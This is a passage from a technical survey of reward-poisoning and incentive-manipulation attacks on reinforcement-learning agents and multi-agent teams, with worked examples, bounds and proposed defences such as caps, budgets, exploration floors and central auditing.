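A one-step choice has no future rewards to discount, so $\gamma$ is 0 and both thresholds equal half the gap. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0. An attacker can lower the first to $1-c$ and raise the second to $c$, which reverses the choice only if $c$ is above 0.5. If the recipient counts only positive incentives, the attacker can raise the second action but not lower the first, so $c$ has to exceed 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves an equivalent result for an attacker that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every action except its favourite. The attack succeeds only if that amount exceeds the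 largest gap.

In longer tasks, the thresholds can be far apart. Zhang and colleagues use a chain of five positions, where an agent loses 0.1 per move and earns 1 at the far end. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the near end, which wastes one move and loses the agent only about 0.14. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy is certified safe if the attacker's limit is below 0.0069, and an attack is guaranteed to exist if the limit is above 0.132. Attacks with a limit of 0.1 also worked in simulations, so a limit just under the upper threshold does not guarantee safety.

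Attacks also work faster when the attacker can see what the victim has learned. With a limit of 0.2, a fixed attack, which ignored the victim's value estimates, left the victim off the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With a limit of 1, an adaptive attack, which used those estimates, needed about 30 steps. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones, so a tight limit removes much of the benefit of seeing what the victim has learned. This matters for LIO because its standard senders use the recipients' policies to work out their incentives.

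The safety certificate assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, which an exploration floor is meant to ensure. The certificate covers only the learner's eventual policy, so an attacker can still do damage before the learner reaches it.

### What the limits protect in the Escape Room

As in the earlier examples, any cap that lets a lone honest sender reward the recipient enough to pull the lever also lets a hostile sender reward it enough to stand still. The episode budget doesn't solve this, because the hostile sender can choose when to use it. In the earlier ER(3,1) example, the cap and budget are both 2, and an honest sender gives 2 for pulling the lever. If the hostile sender gives 2 for standing still on the first step, the recipient collects it and pulls the lever on the second step, which delays the escape by one step. If the hostile sender instead waits until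 the fifth step, standing still throughout is worth $2 \times 0.99^4$, or about 1.92, at the start of the episode. Pulling the lever nets only 1 and ends the episode, so the recipient never pulls it.

More honest senders would help. If $m$ honest senders and $h$ hostile ones all give the full cap, and each budget equals the cap, the recipient pulls the lever when

$$mc - k > hc$$

where $k$ is the cost of pulling. With any cap above that cost, one more honest sender than hostile ones is enough, apart from a small allowance for discounting. Raising the cap further doesn't change the number required.

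The limits protect the agent better when it is at an open door. Leaving is worth 10, so a sender cannot persuade the agent to stay for good with an incentive of 2, but it can still delay the agent. Discounting reduces the agent's reward by only about 0.1 for each step it waits, so a sender that gives 0.11 per step can hold it there until the fifth step. These incentives total 0.44, well within the budget. A designer who cares about both speed and success should compare the cap with both the reward an agent loses in a short delay and the reward for finishing.

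### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attacker can impose a policy while keeping the total change in rewards growing more slowly than the number of episodes, $T$. The test covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are both linear in a list of features describing each action in each state.

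An attacker who wants to keep the total change to the rewards small has to leave the rewards for the target policy unchanged, because the learner will follow that policy in almost every episode and even small changes would add up. The attacker can therefore only make the alternatives look worse. The test searches for reward parameters that keep the target policy's rewards fixed and make its action better than every other by a margin $\epsilon$ in each state that the policy visits. If the largest possible margin is positive, such an attack exists. Otherwise the total change needed grows in proportion to $T$, even against a standard learner with no defences.

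A learner's features can block an attack. Suppose the learner describes the attacker's preferred action by the number 0.5 and the alternative by 1, and predicts each reward as $\theta$ times that number. With $\theta = 1$, the rewards are 0.5 and 1. The attacker cannot lower the second reward without also lowering the first, because both depend on $\theta$. If each action had its own parameter, the attacker could lower the second reward to 0.4 and leave the first at 0.5.

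The test also connects to the earlier thresholds. When every action has its own parameter and the attacker can change each reward by at most $c$, the margin is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{2}{1+\gamma}\,(c - c_3)$$

where $c_3$ is the size above which Zhang and colleagues guarantee an attack. For the one-step choice with a gap of 1, this gives $2c - 1$, which turns positive at 0.5.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using a program that learns linear features for each task. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions and ran up to 20,000 episodes on each. Attacks, judged by the policies the victims learned, succeeded in 97–100% of the versions the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–93% of those it classed as robust. The same task could fall into either class because the learned features varied from run to run, so robustness depends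 partly on how the learner represents its task. In a small game like the Escape Room, where a learner can store a separate value for every action, shared features offer no protection.

### What exploration costs an attacker

Exploration makes an attack more expensive because every random action can reveal the truth. Consider a bandit learner with $n$ actions that usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far, but at step $t$ picks at random with probability $\varepsilon_t$. One action is better than the attacker's favourite by $g$. Each time the learner happens to try it, the attacker has to subtract slightly more than $g$ to keep its average below the favourite's. The expected number of such trials is the sum of $\varepsilon_t/n$, so the total cost is about

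$$g \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\varepsilon_t}{n}$$

If exploration fades so that $\varepsilon_t/n = 1/t$, the sum is roughly $\ln T$. If the learner keeps a constant floor $\varepsilon$, it is $\varepsilon T/n$. For two actions with a gap of 1, the costs are:

| Steps | Exploration fading as 1/t | Constant floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 16 | 500,000 |

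Jun and colleagues prove an upper bound that depends on the same sum plus a noise term, and their attacker does not need to know the true rewards in advance. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proves that any attack on the fading version must change the rewards by a total of at least order $\log T$. With a constant floor, the same reasoning gives a total proportional to $T$. The floor also guarantees that the attacker never controls the random actions.

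The floor's advantage disappears if the recipient renews the sender's budget every episode. With the numbers above, the attack requires 0.05 in incentive rewards per step, or 0.25 in a five-step episode, which is one-eighth of a budget of 2. The floor would have to reach 0.8 for the attack to use the whole budget.

A lifetime limit on negative incentives would make the exploration floor more effective. If the recipient counted at most 1,000 in penalties from one sender over all of training, a manipulator would use up that allowance after about 20,000 steps, and the recipient would then discover the better action by exploring at the floor rate. If exploration instead faded as 1/t, the same allowance would last longer than any realistic training run. A similar limit on positive incentives would not work, because an honest sender may need to reward cooperation indefinitely.

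Refusing all negative incentives is simpler. This would not affect LIO's recipients, since its senders never give any, but MATE and DRIVE rely on penalties. The attacker would then have to reward its favourite action every time the learner chose it. Jun and colleagues note that the total reward this requires is proportional to $T$ however the learner explores. With the numbers above, the learner would choose the favourite in about 95% of steps, so the attacker would have to give about 4.75 in a five-step episode, more than twice the budget of 2.

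Exploration that depends on received rewards is easier to defeat. Upper confidence bound (UCB) learners choose the action with the highest sum of average reward and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as they try that action more often. One very large penalty can stop them from returning to an action. Zuo shows that an attacker can mislead UCB by changing rewards by a total of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, less than for a learner whose random exploration fades as $1/t$.

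A cap removes this shortcut. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 1, and the run lasts 10 million steps. In Zuo's simplest attack, a single penalty of roughly 13 would be enough. With penalties capped at 2, the learner's average for the better action can fall only 1 below that of the action the attacker favours, and the uncertainty bonus outweighs that difference until the learner has tried the better action about 145 times. The total penalty rises to about 290. This calculation ignores sampling noise, but it shows that a cap can help even when it is too loose to make the choice safe.

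### Attacks within an episode limit

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) studied attacks on larger tasks. They limited the change to the reward at each step, the total change in each episode and the share of training steps that the attacker could alter. Their attackers knew neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment worked.

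The simplest attack changed rewards by a fixed amount at random times. Xu and colleagues prove that this attack has no effect if every policy produces episodes of the same length, or if the added rewards favour the same episode length as the task does. In most of their experiments, it barely affected learning. This fits the earlier explanation of why a constant incentive cancels out on average. The *PIMbot* attack did more damage, but its incentives were far larger and its episodes varied in length.

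Two attacks that depended on the learner's action worked much better. In one, the attacker picks a random policy and penalises the learner for following it, which rules out one action or a range of actions in every state. In the other, the attacker penalises the learner for deviating from such a policy. In tests on eight control tasks, both attacks usually led to poor policies, with changes to between 0.5% and 20% of steps. They failed in a few cases, such as against one algorithm on a lunar-landing task.

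Their episode limit was much looser than the budget of 2 proposed for the Escape Room. It could be almost as large as the difference between the best and worst returns, which is about 15 in the Escape Room, where returns run from about -5 to 10. Nobody has tested these attacks against a budget of 2.

### Learners that tolerate some corruption

Some algorithms tolerate corrupted rewards without identifying who is responsible. Researchers measure them by regret, the total reward a learner loses over a run compared with the best policy. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), by Lykouris and colleagues, gave the first such guarantees for episodic tasks in which an attacker can corrupt both rewards and transitions. If $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes, the regret is at worst of order

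$$C\sqrt{T} + C^2$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 corrupted episodes in a million, the first term is 100,000 and the second 10,000, so a rare fault can be costly in a long run. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes the multiplication by $\sqrt{T}$, so the harm from corruption is simply added to the ordinary cost of learning. One of its components is a form of reward-free exploration that estimates the value of every policy in a given set, with an error that grows with the amount of corruption.

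These guarantees are useful for temporary faults, such as a sender whose output is stuck for an hour, but of little use against a teammate that is hostile throughout. If every episode is corrupted, $C$ equals $T$ and the bound exceeds the most a learner could lose.

A known limit on total corruption allows a more useful guarantee. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) studied attackers that secretly replace the learner's chosen action. If the learner knows the total attack cost is at most $A$, their algorithm keeps regret on the order of the larger of $\log T$ and $A$. A lifetime limit on incentives would provide a bound like $A$, but with a budget that renews each episode, that bound would keep growing. Their proof would still need to be adapted from manipulated actions to incentive rewards.

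### Attacking several learners together

An attacker can save effort by treating a team as a single target. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an outsider who alters the rewards in a stored dataset before several agents learn from it. The attacker tries to make each agent's target action a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. In their example, two players have these rewards:

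| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player chooses action 1, a player earns 3 from action 1 and 2 from action 2. If the other player chooses action 2, these rewards fall to 1 and 0. Action 1 is better by 1 in both cases, so an attacker who wants both players to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. An attacker who treats each player as a lone learner would miss this because it ignores the other player's action and compares only each action's average reward. If the other player took the opposite action in 80% of the data, action 1 averages 1.4 and action 2 averages 1.6, so the attacker would alter rewards unnecessarily.

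Dominance can also require large changes to the rewards. Wu and colleagues construct datasets in which the total change needed grows with $nA^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $A$ is the number of actions each has. With three actions, that factor is 6 for two agents and 405 for five. The change is this large because the attacker assumes very little about how the agents learn. An attacker that knew more could aim for something weaker than dominance.

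A hostile teammate rarely needs to control everyone. ER(4,2) has one robot to spare, so the team can still succeed if a hostile robot only refuses to move. But if that robot also gives a teammate a reward of 2 for standing still, and only one honest robot rewards that teammate for doing its part, the team is left one robot short.

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study attacks on agents that are still learning from one another, and prove that changing rewards alone can fail if the altered rewards must stay within their original range. Suppose that range is 0 to 1 and the target policy gives one agent 0. The attacker cannot lower the reward for the alternatives below 0, so it has to raise that agent's reward at every step, and the total change to rewards grows in proportion to the length of training.

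An attacker can succeed with little manipulation when there is enough room to lower other rewards below those of the target policy. For example, in a five-step game whose rewards all lie between 0.9 and 1, the attacker can lower the reward for any deviation by enough to outweigh everything an agent might gain later. Liu and Lai's condition is strict, and they say it may not hold in practice.

Their stronger attack also replaces actions. Whenever an agent deviates from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the learning algorithm, and its total changes to actions and rewards grow more slowly than the number of steps if the agents' regret does too. An ordinary sender of incentives cannot replace another robot's actions unless it can forge commands, so the authentication that Li and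 colleagues recommend should cover commands as well as incentives.

### Planning for the worst case

A learner can also assume that its rewards may have been poisoned and choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible case for the true rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) develops this idea for attackers that change the rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker stops once its target policy is best by some margin, so a runner-up that trails by exactly that margin suggests poisoning.

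Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0. To make the second better by 0.1, the attacker lowers the first to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.55. A learner that expects a margin of 0.1 recognises that the first action may really be worth more and the second less. Its best worst-case policy is to choose each action half the time:

| Situation | Trust the rewards | Plan for the worst case | Best possible |
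|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked: true values 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not attacked: true values 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

In this example, the defence recovers half of the return lost to the attack, and lowers the return by 0.05 when nobody attacks. In general, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true return is never below its return under the poisoned rewards. In their two larger simulations, the defended policy did much better than the attacker's policy as long as the learner did not underestimate the margin.

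If the learner underestimates the margin, the defence fails completely. A learner that looks for margins up to 0.2 would trust rewards of 0.35 and 0.65, because a gap of 0.3 looks genuine. The attacker would have to change each reward by 0.65 instead of 0.55, a modest increase. Expecting larger margins prevents this but makes the learner hedge on more decisions that nobody has tampered with. Noise causes a similar problem because it blurs the exact margins that the defence relies on.

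A cap limits the margin an attacker can create. If the attacker can change each reward by at most 0.6, that margin is always below 1.2, whatever the true gap. But a learner that treated every margin below 1.2 as suspect would hedge on almost every choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma or at the lever. A recipient of incentives is better placed because it already has its task reward, so it only needs to treat what others have added as suspect. It still faces the same kind of problem, as in the earlier trimmed-mean example.

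### Manipulation without incentives

These limits don't apply to an agent that misrepresents its own goals. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The victim earns 1 if the choices are up and right or down and left, and 0 otherwise. The attacker earns 5 if the choices are up and left, and 0 otherwise.

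If the victim knows the attacker's true rewards, it expects the attacker to go left, so it goes down and the attacker gets nothing. The attacker therefore lies about its rewards to make right look like its better choice. The victim then goes up, the attacker goes left, and the attacker gets 5 while the victim gets 0. A cap on incentive rewards would not prevent this because the victim's own rewards have not changed.

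McMahan and colleagues show how to compute such attacks efficiently, even against victims that allow for some uncertainty and plan for the worst case. The attacker invents rewards under which one of its strategies is always best, and a victim that assumes its opponent is rational will then expect that strategy. Their analysis covers a game in which the players plan once. Over repeated episodes, a victim that recorded the attacker's actual moves would see it going left and could switch to down.

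## When the incentives come from a designer that is also learning

So far the incentives have come mostly from other agents, as in LIO. A central designer could instead set every agent's incentives and coordinate them in ways that separate agents can't. But the designer has to learn how the agents respond while they are still learning themselves, and each side can exploit how the other learns.

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose rules and payments so that self-interested participants produce the outcome a designer wants. It usually assumes that participants already play their best response to whatever rules they face.

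A learning agent breaks this assumption because it responds to past payments as well as the current one. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prefers action A to action B by an unknown amount. A designer might try different payments for B to see when the agent switches. Suppose the true difference is 0.4, and the agent always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far. If the designer pays an extra 1 for B for 100 rounds, B's total leads by 60. If the designer then cuts the payment to 0.2, A is better by 0.2 a round, but the agent keeps choosing B for another 300 rounds. A designer that watched only the first 100 of those 300 rounds would wrongly conclude that 0.2 is enough.

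### Spending a limited budget

Choosing where to put incentives is hard even when the agent does best-respond and the designer knows its rewards. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a designer that offers non-negative incentives for particular actions in particular states, up to a total of $B$. The agent then follows the policy with the highest sum of task reward and incentives. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between these paths:

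| Path | Agent's task reward | Designer's reward | Incentive needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Designer's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

With a budget of 1, the designer should put all of it on the last step of the compromise path. An incentive of 0.99 would achieve nothing. At exactly 1, the agent is indifferent, and in the model it is assumed to break ties in the designer's favour. A real learner would need somewhat more than 1.

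Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In their proof, the agent lands at random in one of many places, each with a detour that lowers the agent's own reward but benefits the designer. Choosing which detours to incentivize is equivalent to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit.

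Efficient approximations exist for two kinds of task. If the possible states branch like a tree, one algorithm matches the best result for a budget of $B$ but exceeds that budget by a small fraction. Halving the fraction multiplies the computation time by about eight. If each action always has the same outcome in a given state and the task lasts $H$ steps, another algorithm comes within $H\varepsilon$ of the best result and exceeds the budget by $H\varepsilon$, where the designer chooses $\varepsilon$. In both cases, the budget limits the total incentives the designer offers across all states and actions. It counts each incentive once, even if the agent could collect it several times, so it does not replace a limit on what the agent collects in an episode.

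With many agents, the designer also has to predict how they will respond to one another. Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, do this by simulation. The designer picks a set of incentives, lets simulated agents learn until their behaviour settles, and scores the result. Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to expensive trials, then uses the scores to choose the next set. The search maximises

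$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D - \lambda \Psi\big]$$

where $R_D$ is the designer's reward, $\Psi$ is the total paid to the agents and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. Mguni and colleagues speak of a fixed budget, but this formula only discourages spending. They add an optional condition that the designer must collect at least as much as it pays out.

On a simplified map of part of London with 13 road sections, the search found tolls for three of them that reduced congestion. This took 150 trials of 6,000 learning iterations each, or about 900,000 in total. In another test, the designer steered 2,000 agents into almost exactly the chosen distribution over an area.

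The method's main requirements are that the designer knows the agents' own rewards, at least approximately, and that the task is a potential game, in which a single function rises whenever any agent improves its own result. Traffic congestion is one example. Mguni and colleagues also argue that a small change in incentives moves the agents' equilibrium only slightly, which lets the search learn from nearby trials. This is plausible when agents can divide their traffic among several roads, but it fails for the single agent in the table above, which switches paths all at once when the incentive reaches 1.

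### Paying well, then nothing

Each simulated trial starts with fresh agents, so the trials cannot show what happens when a designer changes the incentives for agents that have already learned. A designer can profit from such a change. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent chooses between three levels of effort. No effort costs the agent nothing and never succeeds, modest effort costs 1/6 and succeeds with probability 1/2, and full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The designer earns 1 from each success and pays the agent a share of it.

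With a constant share, the designer does best by paying 1/3, which is just enough for modest effort, or 2/3, which is just enough for full effort. Either way it keeps an average of 1/3 per round, or 333 over 1,000 rounds. Now suppose it pays slightly more than 2/3 for 500 rounds and nothing for the other 500. The table shows what each level of effort would have earned the agent in total:

| Effort | After 500 paid rounds | Change per unpaid round | After all 1,000 rounds |
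|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 83 | -1/6 | 0 |
| Full | 83 | -1/2 | -167 |

An agent that follows these totals makes full effort while the designer pays, then modest effort for 500 rounds without pay. The designer ends with 417 and the agent with nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues call this schedule a free-fall contract. They prove that no other schedule of shares does better against a mean-based learner, which rarely picks an action whose total is well below the best. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights and EXP3.

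The usual measure of how well an agent has learned is its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned throughout. Here both are 0, so this agent has no regret. Swap regret is stricter because it measures how much more the agent could have earned by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. Replacing modest effort with none would have earned the agent 83 more, so its swap regret is 83.

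*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares the designer's average payoff with its Stackelberg value, the most it could get per round by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the other player best-respond. Under mild conditions, a designer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. It can't do better in the long run if the learner also has no swap regret or has only two actions. But in one game where the learner has three actions, the designer averages about 1 per round against a mean-based learner, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

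The contract example shows why the third action matters. If the agent could choose only between modest effort and none, paying 2/3 for the first half of the time would earn the designer 1/6 per round in that half and 1/2 per round in the second. The average would be 1/3, the same as a constant share earns.

Low swap regret is also necessary to protect a learner from the designer. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner can incur swap regret $R$, there is a game in which a designer gains at least $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so agents can be built with this protection.

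The exploit also requires the designer to know when the interaction will end. In the example, the agent stops working at round 1,000, so if the run continues to round 1,250 and the designer still pays nothing, the designer's average payoff falls back to 1/3. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage a designer can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end times widens. They also find many problems in which a free-fall contract leaves both the designer and a mean-based agent better off than the best constant contract would.

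A designer that is still learning may struggle to exploit other learners. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which finding the best strategy against a mean-based learner takes exponentially long. But against a learner with no swap regret, a designer can match its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the designer gets less than its Stackelberg value.

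None of the recipient's limits on incentive size would stop a free-fall contract, since the designer never gives much more than 2/3 per success and then gives nothing. The checks for unconditional incentives would also miss it, because the agent receives incentives only when it succeeds. Yang and colleagues' lever agent, which kept pulling at a loss after its incentives had faded, may have accidentally undergone something similar. A recipient could watch for this by comparing its recent reward, including incentives, with what it would have earned by doing nothing.

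### Agents that mislead the designer

When a designer learns from agents' choices, the agents have a reason to change those choices to influence what it learns. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, study a designer that sees what an agent chooses but not what the agent earns. If the agent best-responds, the designer's regret, meaning its loss compared with a designer that knew the agent's rewards, grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T \log T}$ over $T$ rounds. But an agent that understands the method can gain by acting as if its rewards were different. For example, an agent willing to do a job for 1 could refuse every offer below 3. If it does so consistently, its choices look the same as those of an agent that needs 3.

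Pretending has a cost, though, because the agent has to turn down offers it would like to accept. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, include that cost in a model of a government that pays people to travel more sustainably. People who find it harder to switch get larger incentives, so a keen cyclist might imitate a driver. The government infers each person's type from past choices, and a cyclist has to keep driving to maintain the pretence. Araldo and colleagues prove that pretending does not pay in any round $t$ for which

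$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{I}\left(\frac{m}{R}\right)^2$$

Here $m$ is the least reward the agent loses per round by pretending, $R$ is the most a change of incentive could add to the agent's expected reward, and $I$ measures how much one choice can reveal about the agent's type. If $I$ is 0.02 and $m$ is half of $R$, the agent has no reason to pretend during the first 25 rounds. If $m$ is a tenth of $R$, this is guaranteed only for the first round.

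A designer that takes longer to classify people can therefore be harder to cheat. Similar types are not necessarily safe, though, because an agent gives up less by imitating a type close to its own. In simulations based on London travel data, with cycling incentives of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for different types, honest behaviour earned more than pretending to be another type. Pretending earned more when the government accepted the claimed type immediately, as in earlier research.

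This result is less reassuring for reinforcement learning because Araldo and colleagues assume that an agent picks one type to imitate and sticks to it, and they explicitly exclude agents that plan for long-term reward. An agent that planned ahead could imitate a driver until the incentive rose, then switch to cycling and collect it until the government noticed.

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) allows for planning of this kind in a simpler game. The designer estimates a number $\zeta$ that describes the agent's preferences from noisy observations of the agent's actions. The agent knows how the designer forms this estimate and would prefer it to be wrong. In one version of the game, it wants the designer to estimate $3\zeta$ instead. The agent can shift the estimate by departing from its best immediate response, but it then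 takes a loss proportional to the square of the departure. A manipulation budget $C$ limits the expected total of these losses over $T$ rounds.

In the worst case, the designer's regret grows in proportion to

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C, T\}\}$$

The $\log T$ term is the regret that comes from learning from noisy data, even when the agent is honest. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 9 over 10,000 rounds, so a manipulation budget of 5 makes little difference, while a budget of 100 raises the regret to the order of 100. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the designer keeps losing a similar amount in every round.

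A designer can achieve this rate without knowing $C$ by averaging all its past observations. No estimation method does better in the worst case. If the designer could reliably tell two nearby values of $\zeta$ apart, an agent with one value could profit by imitating an agent with the other.

A little manipulation can help a designer with a poor method. Güçlü and colleagues consider a designer that uses only the latest observation, so its estimates average about 46% of the true value. A manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round raises that average to about 48% and lowers the designer's average regret from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01 per round, average regret rises to 0.1546. The tiny benefit disappears if the designer corrects its own bias.

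### How small the payments can be

A designer that wants to avoid harm could keep its incentive rewards as small as possible. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study how small these rewards can be and still move no-regret learners from one equilibrium to a better one. They assume that the designer knows the game and that task rewards lie between 0 and 1.

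A fixed incentive budget can fail if the game lasts long enough. Suppose two agents can coordinate on either A or B, and the designer prefers B. The agents can keep playing A until the designer's offers make another action more attractive. In the proof, they collect more than 0.5 each time they are drawn away from A, so a total budget of 100 can draw them away at most 200 times. After that, they can play A forever and still count as no-regret learners.

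The total therefore has to grow, but the average payment can shrink towards zero. In a game where everyone acts once per round, the designer gives each agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium a small payment $\alpha$, plus 1 if any other agent fails to play its part. An agent that doesn't play its part gets nothing. The extra 1 covers the most an agent could lose because others fail to play their parts. Playing its part therefore earns each agent at least $\alpha$ more than any alternative, whatever the others do. Once all agents comply, the designer pays each only $\alpha$ per round.

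A smaller $\alpha$ costs less but takes longer to work. If each of $n$ agents has a regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, the best balance in the proof keeps the average payment to each agent below $4\sqrt{n}/T^{1/4}$. For two agents, this gives:

| Rounds | Highest average payment per agent | Highest total per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 179,000 |
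| 100 million | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

Reducing the average tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, so "vanishing" payments are of little practical use in a short training run.

They also work only if the target is already an equilibrium without incentives. Opening the door in ER(2,1) and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma are not, so the designer has to keep giving a reward of at least 1 per pull in the first game and at least 1 to each player per round in the second.

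Zhang, Chen and colleagues cover such cases by having the designer aim for the highest possible reward net of its payments. Against the most resistant no-regret learners, no designer can exceed this target in the long run. Their method reaches it without knowing the agents' rewards in advance, and the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$.

To learn the rewards, the designer keeps lowering the payment for whichever action an agent chooses and raising the payments for the others. If an agent prefers A to B by 0.4, the average payments settle at 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the gap between them reveals the preference. With several agents, the designer studies one at a time, using private signals to tell the others what to play and paying them to comply. The signals also stop earlier payments from distorting the results, as long as each agent learns separately for each signal.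 The number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to the number of agents times the number of joint actions, apart from logarithmic factors. With three actions per agent, that product is 18 for two agents and 1,215 for five.

A cap on payments can interfere with steering when agents act in sequence. Zhang, Farina and colleagues describe a game in which everyone gains if all $n$ agents cooperate, but each can take a smaller, safer reward alone. If the designer sees only what happened, it can't reward willingness to cooperate in situations that never arose. It can encourage cooperation without also paying agents that already cooperate at only one point in the game, and that point comes up $1/n$ as often as the choice the payment has to outweigh. The payment there must exceed $n/2$, which for ten agents is five times the largest task reward. The designer can still succeed if it can raise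 its maximum payment in proportion to $T^{1/8}$, but a recipient with a fixed cap would ignore any payment above that cap.

All these guarantees require agents to have low regret when the payments count as part of their reward. An adversary that doesn't care about its own reward can ignore the payments. Nobody has shown that the policy-gradient agents receiving LIO's incentives meet the low-regret condition.

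### Central audit

The central unit suggested by Nikkhoo and colleagues could either set the incentives itself or audit those that agents send one another. No experiment in the work discussed here compares these arrangements, so the case for each rests on reasoning.

An auditor can detect patterns that a single recipient can't. If three adversaries each give a recipient a reward of 2, each stays within its own budget, but the auditor can detect that the same three senders are rewarding idleness across the team. It can also enforce a limit on every sender, such as LIO's maximum of 2.

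Auditing incentives well takes more than a list of those given. Such a list shows what a sender gave for the action a recipient took, but not what it would have given for other actions. The auditor should therefore record the rule each sender uses to set incentives, or test that rule on sample actions. It would also need to follow recipients' rewards over time, because a free-fall contract looks normal in any single round. Collecting this information could conflict with privacy. *MEDIATE*, for example, is designed to hide each agent's proposed token from the other agents.

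The drawback is that one fault can now affect the whole team:

| Role of the central unit | If it stops working | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all incentives | Every incentive stops | It can reward the wrong actions for every agent, up to each recipient's cap |
| Approves each payment | Every incentive stops, unless recipients have a fallback | It can block honest payments, or let hostile ones through up to each recipient's cap |
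| Reads a log afterwards | Payments continue unchecked | It can overlook hostile senders or accuse honest ones |

A central designer is the riskiest choice because its recipients have no other sender to compare it with. They cannot, for instance, use a trimmed mean to discard extreme incentives. Blocking payments is less dangerous than inventing them, but it would still make the team fail in the Escape Room.

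The safest arrangement is probably an auditor that can reject or reduce incentive rewards but can't create or increase them. Recipients would keep their own caps and budgets, and would rely on those alone whenever they lost contact with the auditor. An attacker could disable the audit by cutting the connection, so these limits have to be tight enough to work without the auditor.

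## Testing the safeguards before relying on them

No published experiment appears to have tested the *PIMbot* safeguards, either in the papers that recommend them or since. Predictions of what each safeguard should do have so far come from calculations, and a convincing test would be able to show those predictions to be wrong. Repeating the constant incentive reward of 50 would be too easy a test, because a recipient could pass it by ignoring any sender whose rewards never change, and an attacker could get round that rule by varying the rewards.

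### An attacker that adapts

In 2026, Li and colleagues built a more flexible attacker that influences the team through both the incentives it sends and its own actions, adjusting the balance between the two during training. Its two objectives are to earn more than its teammates and to push the team's total reward up or down. The attack also takes little compute. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer used in robots, it caused short bursts of extra processor load but no sustained overload.

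Besides LIO, they attacked a method called Reciprocators, which Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed to reward agents for returning favours and retaliating against harm. A Reciprocator keeps a balance $B$ for each other agent, which is how much that agent has raised the Reciprocator's expected return, minus how much the Reciprocator has raised that agent's. At each step it adds to its own reward

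$$B_{t-1}\,V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the estimated effect of its current action on the other agent's expected return. If the balance is 2, an action that helps the other agent by 0.5 earns the Reciprocator an extra 1. If the balance is -2, an action that harms the other agent by 0.5 earns the same.

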